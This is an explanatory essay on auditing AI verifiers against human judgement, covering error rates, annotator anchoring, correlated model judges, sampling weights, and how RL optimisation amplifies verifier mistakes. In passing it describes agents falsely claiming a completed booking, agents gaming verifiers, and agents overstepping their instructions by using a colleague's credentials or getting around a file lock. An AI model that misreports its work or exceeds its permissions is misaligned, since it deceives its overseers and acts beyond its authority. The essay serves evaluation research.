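# Auditing verifiers against human judgement, and why their errors compound under optimisation

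## What verifiers do and the two ways they err

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects the output of an AI system. It may be a short program that compares an answer with an answer key, a set of software tests, or another AI model that reads and judges the output. Developers count the verdicts to measure how good a system is. They also use them to change the system, by training it on outputs that passed or by keeping a code change when more outputs pass with it. A mistaken verdict can therefore affect the published score, the system itself, or both. Auditing a verifier means comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually from people (who make mistakes too), and counting the disagreements.

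### One booking, several verifiers

Suppose an agent, an AI system that acts over many steps, is asked to book a table for four at a named restaurant on Friday at seven. It clicks and types in a web browser, then reports that it has booked the table. Something then has to check whether it actually made the booking.

*Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web agents, used GPT-4V to verify restaurant bookings on OpenTable's live site, because a live site is difficult to check with a program. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, was given the final screenshot and a condensed history of the agent's actions. It passed a run if the date and time, party size and user details were right and the agent had clicked the button that completes the reservation.

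Read literally, that list lets some failures through. It doesn't include the restaurant, so a booking at the wrong place could meet all four conditions. GPT-4V may well have noticed such a mistake, but the list didn't require it to. Clicking a button also doesn't guarantee a reservation. *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings of people using software into instructions for agents, has a stricter checklist for the same task. It requires opening the list of reservations afterwards and checking the restaurant, the date and time, the party size, the special request and the status "Confirmed".

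A program can do this checking if it can see the site's data. For *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) built replicas of eleven popular websites, including OpenTable. Their program compares the data that the replica stores in the browser before and after the run, and it accepts the booking only if every expected value matches exactly, whatever the agent claims. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction using the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes verifiers automatically. When the stored data and the agent's transcript both bear on a requirement, the system gives precedence to the data, because the transcript is the evidence an agent can most easily fake.

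Exact matching can also reject acceptable work. Suppose the user wanted a window table and the expected note reads "window table please", but the agent typed "table by the window, if possible". An exact match on the note fails a booking that nearly anyone would be happy with. *WAREX* (2025), a reliability study of web agents, used a model to judge runs on the REAL sites, on the grounds that the model was more accurate than the check on stored data. Reading the data isn't automatically the better method, because it is only as good as the expected values that somebody wrote down.

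Sometimes the task doesn't make clear what counts as success. For example, a user might ask for a table through Resy, and the agent might book the same table through OpenTable, a rival service. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) judges success by the user's primary intent, which here is to get the table, and assumes that most users would be flexible about the platform.

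### What each kind of verifier compares the output with

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the output, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the answer key, using string rules, a numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the standard difficulty that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a checker that compares strings may treat them as different. Anthropic describes a grader that marked 96.12 as wrong because the key gave 96.124991….

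A test suite runs the output, or inspects what it left behind, and compares the result with expected behaviour. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, the agent writes a patch, which passes only if the project's failing tests now succeed and no other test breaks. The stored-data check in REAL works similarly, but its assertions are about a reservation rather than a function. Both checks cover only what somebody thought to write down. According to *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), such programs err by failing correct outputs on things they check and passing faulty outputs on things they don't.

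A model judge is a language model that compares the output with the task description as it understands it. Sometimes the judge also gets a reference answer. In the OpenTable experiment, the judge was GPT-4V, prompted with a few conditions. A judge can recognise a valid route that no test-writer foresaw, and it can assess things such as layout or tone that are hard to put into code. According to Shi and colleagues, it typically fails by giving credit for work that it could not verify.

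A rubric breaks success into separate criteria, and a model scores the output against each of them. For the table, the criteria might be the restaurant, the time, the party size and a confirmed status. Rosset and colleagues have a model write the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run, because a model that writes and scores in one step tailors the criteria to what the agent did. Models still add requirements that the user never stated, and an agent can lose points for skipping them. The result is the fraction of available points earned, so someone has to choose a cut-off before the rubric can be used to accept or reject an output. The fraction can also vary for the same output. Shi and colleagues gave their own judge three identical copies of one output and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

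Real systems combine these methods. Garg and colleagues use a model with a rubric to grade tasks that ask for information, a data check for tasks that change something, and both for tasks that do both.

### Counting the errors

Any verifier that answers yes or no can be wrong in only two ways. It can accept a failure (a false positive) or reject a success (a false negative). Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts to book tables, and a careful person then phones the restaurants to find out which attempts succeeded. The numbers in this example are invented.

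| | Booking succeeded | Booking failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 396 true positives (TP) | 96 false positives (FP) | 492 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 false negatives (FN) | 504 true negatives (TN) | 508 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 96 / 600 = 16% |
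| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 4 / 400 = 1% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − FNR | 396 / 400 = 99% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 396 / 492 = 80.5% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all runs | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.80 |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0.99 − 0.16 = 0.83 |

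People often confuse the denominators of these rates. The FPR is the share of failed runs that the verifier accepted, which here is 16% of the 600 failed bookings. Someone with an accepted booking needs the precision instead, which is the chance that the booking is real. The TPR has other names, such as sensitivity in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026).

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The verifier accepts 49.2% of runs, and 40% of runs succeed. If acceptance and success were independent, they would agree on "yes" in 0.492 × 0.40 = 19.7% of runs and on "no" in 0.508 × 0.60 = 30.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The actual agreement is 90%. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.900 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

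Youden's J is the rate at which the verifier accepts successes minus the rate at which it accepts failures. At J = 1, the verifier separates the two perfectly. At J = 0, it accepts both at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about whether the booking succeeded. Below zero, it accepts failures at a higher rate than successes.

There is also the number that gets published. The verifier score is 49.2%, the share of runs accepted, while the true score is 40%.

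### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

A stricter verifier, which requires an exact match on every field, checks the same 1,000 runs. It rejects 88 good bookings and accepts only 12 bad ones, for a total of 100 mistakes, as many as before.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 2% |
| FNR | 1% | 22% |
| Precision | 80.5% | 96.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.78 |
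| Youden's J | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Verifier score (true score 40%) | 49.2% | 32.4% |

Accuracy does not distinguish these two verifiers, and kappa barely does, but the lenient one makes the agent look nine points better than it is and the strict one makes it look almost eight points worse. A diner who relies on the verdict would want the strict verifier, while an engineer looking for every run that might have worked could reasonably prefer the lenient one.

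Real verifiers can also have similar accuracy but very different error rates. Rosset and colleagues ran an existing judge for web tasks on two underlying models and compared both versions with human labels on 140 runs. Accuracy rose slightly, from 0.67 with the older model to 0.70 with the newer one, but the FPR fell from 0.45 to 0.10 and the FNR rose from 0.24 to 0.44.

Precision has a further catch: it depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the verifier. Writing b for the base rate,

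precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

If the agent's tasks were harder (Saturday evenings at popular restaurants, say), only 100 of 1,000 runs might succeed. With its error rates unchanged, the lenient verifier would accept 99 of the 100 successes and 144 (16%) of the 900 failures. Its precision would drop from 80.5% to 40.7%, because only 99 of the 243 bookings it accepted would be real. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 6%.

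Kappa also falls, from 0.80 to 0.51, while J stays at 0.83 because it depends only on the two error rates. Precision and kappa measured on easy tasks therefore don't carry over to hard ones. The FPR and FNR do carry over if the verifier behaves the same way on the new runs as it did on the old ones, but that is a big assumption.

### Climbing on the verdict

A verdict usually has consequences. *AgentProofBench* (2026) studies programs that check the work of web agents, where a rejection can send the agent back to make more edits and an acceptance can release the result. Verdicts can also guide hill-climbing, in which a person or an algorithm repeatedly changes the system and keeps the changes that raise its measured score.

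The simplest way to optimise against a verifier is to pick the best of many samples: the agent attempts the task several times and the verifier chooses which attempt to keep. The agent doesn't change, so this is optimisation only in a loose sense, but it already applies selection pressure. Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which rises with k. Anthropic notes that pass@k suits cases where one working solution is enough. But a user who receives k attempts still needs the verifier to identify one that works.

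Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns the verdict into a training signal. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a distribution over outputs, produces a group of attempts at the same task. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm then makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, each attempt gets an "advantage":

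advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Say the verifier accepts two attempts out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of the two accepted attempts never booked a table, it gets +1.73 all the same. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, false positives included. (When all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.)

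The OpenTable experiment used other training methods, but it shows how much can depend on one verifier, because GPT-4V supplied both the training rewards and the success scores. The starting model succeeded in 18.6% of runs. One round of training on 600 successful runs raised this to 67.2%, and the full method, with a search over possible actions while the agent works, reached 95.4%. The improvement may be entirely real, but some of it could reflect errors in GPT-4V's scoring.

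Evolutionary and other automated search can change a program rather than the model's weights. The search proposes variants, a verifier scores them, and the better ones seed the next round. AlphaEvolve used this method to find scheduling heuristics that now run in Google's production infrastructure, and some coding agents rewrite their own code in a similar loop. Zhang and colleagues observe that every such loop selects its next version by a verdict, so the loop also optimises for flaws in the verifier. A similar loop can revise the verifier itself. Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite their verifier's prompts, keeping edits that raised kappa against human labels and undoing any that raised the FPR. The agent ran about as many experiments in a day as the human expert had in three weeks.

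Developers can also optimise against a verifier by hand, without a training algorithm. They run a benchmark, read some failures, adjust a prompt or a tool, then run the benchmark again and use the score to decide whether to keep the change. Anthropic advises teams to start with tasks on which the agent mostly fails, so that it has room to improve. Anthropic's *Evals for taste*, a conference talk on an agent that makes slides, describes a rubric-driven evaluation that returns results within six hours of each model change.

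Optimisation changes the runs that the verifier will see next. The lenient verifier's FPR of 16% was measured on 600 failed bookings by one version of one agent. If that agent gets better at booking tables, the base rate of success rises, and at a fixed FPR precision rises with it. But optimisation could also favour the failures that the verifier accepts, which would raise both the FPR and the score, so an error rate that looks small at the start may not stay small.

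## Human judgement as the reference

The error rates in the booking example were exact because a careful person phoned the restaurants. Audits of real verifiers seldom have such a reliable check. Annotators normally judge whether the agent succeeded from the task and a record of the run (screenshots, actions and the agent's closing message). Each label therefore records one person's judgement, which depends on their instructions and how closely they looked. That judgement is usually good evidence of whether the agent booked the table, but an audit counts every disagreement with it as a verifier error, and some disagreements have other causes.

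### Verifier error, human error and specification error

The verifier is often wrong. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The run scored 5 out of 9 on an older rubric and failed, because three of the criteria required ticket prices and links that the user had never requested. It scored 5 out of 6 on a corrected rubric and passed.

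Annotators are sometimes wrong. In the same study, one task was to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the agent's result because the agent had set the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the filtered list.

And sometimes the task doesn't define what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues give the example "where is NeurIPS 2025 being hosted?", a question about a machine learning conference that had a secondary venue in Mexico City. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an answer that names only the main venue is complete, and nothing in the question settles it. This is a specification error, and improving the verifier won't remove it, because somebody first has to decide what the task means.

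A single yes-or-no label hides this third case. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model the ratings of one item as

O = F E θ.

Here θ holds the shares of raters who, reading carefully, would accept only "success", only "failure", or either. E adds lapses of attention, F describes how raters choose when they find both answers reasonable but can give only one, and O is the resulting split of answers. In an invented example, 20% of raters accept only "success", 10% accept only "failure" and 70% accept either. If nobody's attention lapses and those who accept either pick "success" 40% of the time, then 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 48% answer "success", so the majority label is "failure". If a verifier accepts this output, that counts as a false positive, although 90% of the raters would have found its verdict acceptable.

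Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of comments. The judge selected by standard agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several defensible answers. Whether a comment is toxic is more a matter of opinion than whether a reservation exists, so the damage is probably smaller for most agent tasks. In any case, it is easy to let annotators tick both answers or choose "maybe".

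People may also not know their own standard until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model that extracted names from tweets. Five of them wanted new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, and later required only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. In the same study, one verifier had different error rates for two participants. One wanted "Nike" left out if it came from the hashtag #Nike, while the other wanted it included without the hash sign. Both got the same program, which checked for the hash character and matched only the second participant's grades.

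Because of drift, early and late labels in one audit can follow different standards, so annotators need a pilot round and a chance to revise. For *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of how models reason their way to biased answers, two authors labelled 12 samples and reached a kappa of only 0.25 on one category, which rose to 1.00 after they refined the guidelines. Perfect agreement on 12 samples isn't much of a test, but 0.25 is strikingly low for two people on the same project.

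Benchmark builders can also remove ambiguity before labelling begins. For *OSReward*, a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators write about 1,500 instructions. Other annotators discarded the ambiguous, ungrounded or unanswerable ones, which left about 800. Three people then labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers discussed the runs on which the three disagreed. The work took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 finished labels, or about 47 minutes per label. Because the ambiguous instructions were removed, the labels reveal less about how a verifier handles the vague requests that real users make.

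### Outcome success and process success

Some disagreements disappear once people say which kind of success they mean. Suppose an agent finds the right product in an online shop, but the site requires a login before anything can be added to the basket. The agent has no password, so it reports the problem and stops. It acted correctly throughout, even though it didn't complete the user's task.

Rosset and colleagues give such a run two labels. *Outcome success* means that a reasonable user would consider the task done, and this run fails. *Process success* measures how well the agent carried out the task in the circumstances, and this run gets full credit. The process score is the rubric score over the criteria that apply, with a cut-off of 0.8. The agent loses no process points for login walls, sold-out products or closed businesses, but it does for choosing the wrong product or giving up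 after one failed attempt. If it leaves an unrequested item in the basket, the outcome is a failure, but the process score drops only partly.

Which of the two labels is right depends on the purpose. A developer may not want training to penalise an agent for a login wall it could not pass, while a customer only cares whether the product is on its way. But an auditor who mixes the two, comparing an outcome verifier with process labels, will record a false negative at every login wall, even when the verifier and the annotator were each correct by their own criterion. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding runs ruined by anti-bot blocks or network failures, so that a failure in their data reflects the agent and not its surroundings.

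The same choice comes up when an agent gets the right answer in the wrong way. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Sun and colleagues fail an answer that the agent never obtained or verified in the environment, even if it is true, whereas a program that compares the answer with a key would pass it.

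### One set of runs, labelled twice

Rosset and colleagues' CUAVerifierBench, a collection of human-labelled web runs, gives unusually direct evidence of how much a label depends on what the annotator has been told. Annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs by Fara-7B, a Microsoft web agent. Two annotators labelled each run, after practising on ten runs with known answers. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and the verifier's criteria without any scores. In the informed stage, they saw the verifier's verdict and rubric scores and said whether they agreed. The majority vote became the outcome label, with a third vote to break ties.

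The rates and kappas below are the published ones for outcome success. The counts are worked out from them.

| | Blind labels | Informed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, rejected by the verifier | 18 | 6 |
| Runs labelled failed | 77 | 89 |
| Of these, accepted by the verifier | 4 | 4 |
| Verifier's FNR | 62% | 35% |
| Verifier's FPR | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa between verifier and labels | 0.39 | 0.63 |

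The verifier and its verdicts are the same in both columns. Its apparent FNR nearly halved because annotators reversed 34 (16.6%) of their individual outcome verdicts. Of these, 31 changed from success to failure, and two changed from failure to success, which agreed with the verifier. Only one reversal moved away from the verifier's verdict.

This matters for the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues support it by comparing the verifier's kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs of the verifier, with a range of 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. But the 0.58 uses the informed labels. Against the blind labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other at that stage was 0.57, so the claim fails on the blind evidence. The verifier also has an advantage because its figures compare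 it with a majority label, which should contain fewer slips than one person's, whereas the annotators' figures compare two individuals, on the 103 runs that had two raters.

Kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 even though the annotators' raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. The published figures imply that an average annotator accepted about 39% of runs at first and 25% afterwards, and the higher rejection rate made chance agreement more likely. Kappa for process success was lower at both stages, at 0.45 and 0.40, so annotators seem to find it harder to agree on how well an agent worked than on whether it finished.

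### Better informed, or anchored?

There is good reason to think the revised labels are better. One annotator described the changes in detail. In a task about UPS drop-off points, the agent listed services that sounded normal for UPS, and the annotator initially gave credit. The verifier's reasoning prompted a second look at the screenshots, which showed none of those services. In another task, the agent found the neighbourhood maps the user wanted but never passed them on. Anyone can check such points against the record. The annotators' majority labels still differed from the verifier on 10 of the original 22 runs, so they did not simply defer to it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), on labelling text in several languages, also reports that a model sometimes caught examples people had overlooked.

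People lean towards a suggestion even when it is wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports this anchoring in crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, and leaves open whether experts would resist it better. Recording a blind verdict first, as *WhoSaidIt* also does, protects that verdict but not any revision made after seeing the suggestion.

The direction of the flips doesn't show why annotators changed their minds. In 18 of the 22 runs where the blind label and the verifier differed, the annotators had accepted what the verifier rejected, so most of the possible switches to the verifier's verdict were from success to failure. Control groups could have answered the question if some annotators had taken a second look without seeing the verdict and others had read an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict, but the study included neither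 group.

The informed labels are probably closer to the truth where the verifier pointed to something concrete in a screenshot. They are still a poor basis for ranking verifiers, because one of the verifiers being ranked influenced them. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations of a similar problem in medicine, where two tests are compared using an imperfect reference. Strong bias in the difference between the tests arose only if one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other's did not. Labels revised in light of one verifier's verdicts come close to that situation. A new annotator who has not seen the verdicts could decide the labels for the flipped runs instead.

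### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Annotators' mistakes limit how closely an accurate verifier can agree with them, but that limit is higher than the agreement between annotators, which researchers often treat as the maximum. Suppose the two Browserbase annotators made independent mistakes, equally often in both directions. Their blind agreement of 79.6% would then mean that each was wrong on about 11.5% of runs, since 0.885² + 0.115² ≈ 0.796. A perfect verifier would agree with either of them on 88.5% of runs, for a kappa of about 0.75. So a verifier that reaches a kappa of 0.57 with one annotator has only matched another fallible annotator and can still improve. A kappa above 0.75 would mean that the verifier was reproducing that annotator's mistakes.

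Agreement also can't reveal errors that annotators share. Twelve of the 29 success labels disappeared between the two stages, yet the number of runs on which the annotators disagreed fell only from 21 to 18. If the revised labels are right, the annotators had often agreed on the wrong label.

A benchmark can therefore report high agreement and still contain many bad labels. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts on web agents label 1,302 runs, usually with one expert per run. A second annotator labelled one subset, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues later had an expert re-read 30 runs that were labelled successful and had ended within the step limit, and the expert rejected the label for 8 of them.

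They call this an FPR of 0.27, but an FPR is a share of failed runs, and 8 in 30 is a share of runs *labelled successful*. Among runs that ended within the limit, 312 were labelled successful and 283 were labelled failed. If the same share of the 312 were wrong and every failure label were right, the annotators would have accepted about 83 of 366 failed runs, for an FPR of 23%. The two numbers are close only because the labels split almost evenly. If a tenth of the runs had been labelled successful, the same 27% would correspond to an FPR of about 3%.

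Thirty runs is also a small sample, and the re-reading could find only false passes, since nobody re-read the failures. One rejected run is a plain error, because the task asked for an item with a desktop screenshot and the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. Other rejections may reflect a difference in guidelines, which would make them specification errors.

### What label errors do to a perfect verifier

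Suppose a verifier never errs, the agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 runs, and annotators mislabel 5% of successes and 5% of failures. That error rate is modest for the field. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions.

| | Labelled success | Labelled failure | Total |
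|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, verifier accepts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Failed, verifier rejects | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The audit finds that the verifier rejected 40 of 230 "successes", an FNR of 17.4%, and accepted 10 of 770 "failures", an FPR of 1.3%. All 50 disagreements are human mistakes. The FNR comes out so high because failures are common: 5% of 800 failures puts 40 false entries into a fairly small group of successes. With a base rate b and a label error rate e in both directions,

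apparent FNR = (1 − b)e / ((1 − b)e + b(1 − e)).

This apparent false negative rate is 5% when the base rate of success is 50%, but it rises to 50% when the base rate is 5%. On very hard tasks, a perfect verifier would therefore seem to reject half of all successes. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the false positive rate is inflated instead.

Anyone who knows the label error rates can undo the distortion. Annotators labelled 190 of the 200 accepted runs successful. If x of those runs truly succeeded, then 0.95x + 0.05(200 − x) = 190, which gives x = 200. The same calculation for the 800 rejected runs gives no true successes, so the verifier's corrected error rates are both zero. Medical researchers have long used such corrections. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* covers three, which apply when the reference's error rates are known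 and its errors are independent of the test's, given the patient's true condition.

That independence is doubtful for agents. Suppose the verifier in the example made exactly the annotators' 50 mistakes. The audit would find no errors, although the true FPR and FNR would both be 5%. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse, depending on whether the two tend to err on the same cases. People and models misjudge agents for the same reasons. Sun and colleagues found that model judges are easily fooled when an agent declares a failed task complete, and the Browserbase annotator admitted giving too much credit to workflows that looked mostly correct.

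### Replacing people with a panel of models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect and, as the flips suggest, often wrong. A panel of models might supply the reference instead. If nine judges each did better than chance and made independent mistakes, their majority vote could be far more accurate than any one of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and their majority served as the reference. Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each judge got wrong and measured how strongly the errors of each pair were correlated. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of effective independent votes is

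k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

More judges of the same sort would barely help, since the formula can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Using different companies' models didn't help much either: the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two further inference datasets the best member beat the panel. (Someone still needs human labels to find out which member is best.)

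All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Auditors who used unanimous verdicts as reference labels would therefore have almost twice the error rate of the 5% example. A model verifier would probably share many of those errors, so the audit would make it look better than it is.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people carry between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same datasets. He draws labels at random from the pooled answers, so the estimate misses habits that particular people share and may be too high. The human majority is also a debatable standard on ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't fully explain the models' low count, though, because the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Newer models might be less correlated,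 and Kohli tested classification and preference tasks, not long agent runs.

When at least one judge on the panel dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so auditors could send those items to people first. They would also need people to check some of the unanimous items.

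## Estimating a verifier's error rates from a labelled sample

Human labels take too long to collect for every run, so auditors label a sample and use it to estimate the verifier's error rates. The calculation is short, but it has to match how they drew the sample, or the estimates will be wrong even if every label is right.

Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of an agent's 1,000 runs and rejects 400, for a verifier score of 60%. People have time to label 200 of these runs, and we optimistically assume that their labels are all correct.

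### Drawing and weighting the sample

The auditors first write down what counts as success, including awkward cases such as an agent that stops at a login wall. Then they choose the population, the set of runs that the error rates will describe. To check the 60%, they need to use these 1,000 runs rather than a convenient batch from last month's agent.

Sampling accepted and rejected runs separately is often better than sampling all runs at random, because one group may be small. Here a random sample of 200 runs would include about 120 accepted runs and 80 rejected ones, but if the verifier had accepted only 20 runs, the sample would include about four of them. The auditors draw 100 accepted runs and 100 rejected ones, shuffle them together and hide the verdicts from the people who label them. The labellers find that 12 of the accepted runs failed and 10 of the rejected runs succeeded.

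Each labelled run must also be weighted by the number of runs it represents. The 100 accepted runs in the sample represent 600, so each counts six times, and each rejected run counts four times.

| Verdict and label | Runs labelled | Weight | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, succeeded | 88 | 6 | 528 |
| Accepted, failed | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Rejected, succeeded | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Rejected, failed | 90 | 4 | 360 |

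The FPR is 72 / (72 + 360) = 16.7%, and the FNR is 40 / (40 + 528) = 7.0%. The true score is about (528 + 40) / 1,000 = 56.8%.

Pooling the 200 labels without weights gives an FPR of 12 / 102 = 11.8%, which is too low, and an FNR of 10 / 98 = 10.2%, which is too high. This makes the verifier look stricter than it is and understates its bigger problem, which is accepting failures. Rejected runs make up half of the labels but only 40% of the population, so pooling gives too much weight to correctly rejected failures, which count in the denominator of the FPR, and to wrongly rejected successes, which count in the numerator of the FNR.

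In diagnostic testing this is called verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks suspicious, so a study that includes only patients who had a biopsy contains too many positive scans. The study therefore overstates the share of cancers the scan detects and understates the share of healthy patients it clears. The example has the opposite bias because the auditors oversampled rejections.

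Many teams read only the runs their verifier accepted, since those are the ones they plan to use. They learn the precision (88% here) but can't calculate either error rate, because they don't know how many of the rejected runs truly failed.

The FPR also depends on the mix of failures in the population. Suppose the agent had crashed another 432 times and the verifier had rejected every crash. The number of failures would double and the FPR would halve to 8.3%, even though the verifier would be no better at spotting a booking at the wrong restaurant.

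### How far off the rates could be

A second sample of 200 runs would give somewhat different rates. Let a be the share of accepted runs that failed (12%) and b the share of rejected runs that succeeded (10%). A standard approximation works with the logarithm of the odds, FPR / (1 − FPR), whose variance is about

(1 − a) / (100a) + b / (100(1 − b)) = 0.073 + 0.001.

Taking 1.96 standard deviations either side and converting back gives a 95% interval for the FPR of 10.5% to 25.5%. The same method gives 4.0% to 12.0% for the FNR.

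Nearly all the uncertainty about the FPR comes from the accepted runs, where the estimate depends on just 12 errors. Labelling another 100 accepted runs would narrow the interval to about 12% to 23%, while labelling another 100 rejected runs would hardly change it. The reverse is true for the FNR. So the auditors should decide which error worries them more before they choose which runs to label next.

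Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all. That doesn't make the error rate zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n independent labels is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such luck solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

r ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a verifier correctly rejects all of 100 randomly chosen failures, its FPR could still be 3%. An auditor who wants to claim an FPR below 1% needs about 300 labelled failures and not one false positive among them.

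The rule applies only to the group of runs that n counts. If all 100 labelled accepted runs in the example had been genuine successes, the rule would put failures at no more than 3% of accepted runs, or 18 of the 600. With 360 failures among the rejected runs, the FPR could then be as high as 18 / (18 + 360) = 4.8%.

Rare errors are hard to find by random sampling. If 1% of accepted runs succeeded by cheating, a random sample of 100 accepted runs would include none of them 37% of the time. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned in 2025 that spot-checks may not catch such infrequent behaviour. It set up model reviewers to flag too much, had people examine the flags, and stored the people's labels for reuse. An auditor can treat the flagged runs as a third group, label many of them, and give each a lower weight in the estimate to correct for oversampling.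 The auditor still has to label some unflagged runs to find out what the reviewers missed.

### Several runs of one task

These intervals assume that the labels are independent, but agents usually attempt each task several times. Suppose the 100 accepted runs came from 20 booking tasks with five attempts each. If the verifier misreads one restaurant's confirmation page, it will probably misread it on all five attempts.

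With m runs per task and a correlation r between the errors on the same task, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

If r is 0.5, the factor is 3, and the 100 labels carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The margin of error on the 12% grows from roughly 6 points to 11.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides an extreme case. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user from there, to see whether coding agents would overstep their instructions. To test realism, they compared 90 continuations with real sessions, but the continuations came from only ten original sessions. Differences between those sessions accounted for 92% of the variance in the realism scores. With r = 0.92 and m = 9, the formula gives the equivalent of about 11 independent results. Lim and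 Neo therefore calculated their intervals from the ten session averages.

An auditor who can choose the sample should label one run from each of 100 tasks rather than five from each of 20. If the sample already contains repeated runs, a bootstrap can account for them. The auditor draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the error rate, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

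### Thirty labels for three judges

The same study includes a small audit of the kind described above. Lim and Neo used three model judges, each of which checked for one sort of overstepping: using a colleague's credentials, getting around the lock on a read-only file, or editing files when the user had only asked a question. A positive verdict means the judge found the behaviour.

One annotator checked ten runs per judge, made up of four positives, three negatives and three borderline cases. The annotator saw the rubric and what the agent had seen, but not the verdict or the agent's name, and could answer "can't tell". Lim and Neo weighted precision and recall (the TPR) by the size of each group.

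| Judge | Runs judged | Agreed with annotator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credentials | 300 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Locked file | 600 | 8 of 8 (2 "can't tell") | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only questions | 300 | 7 of 10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

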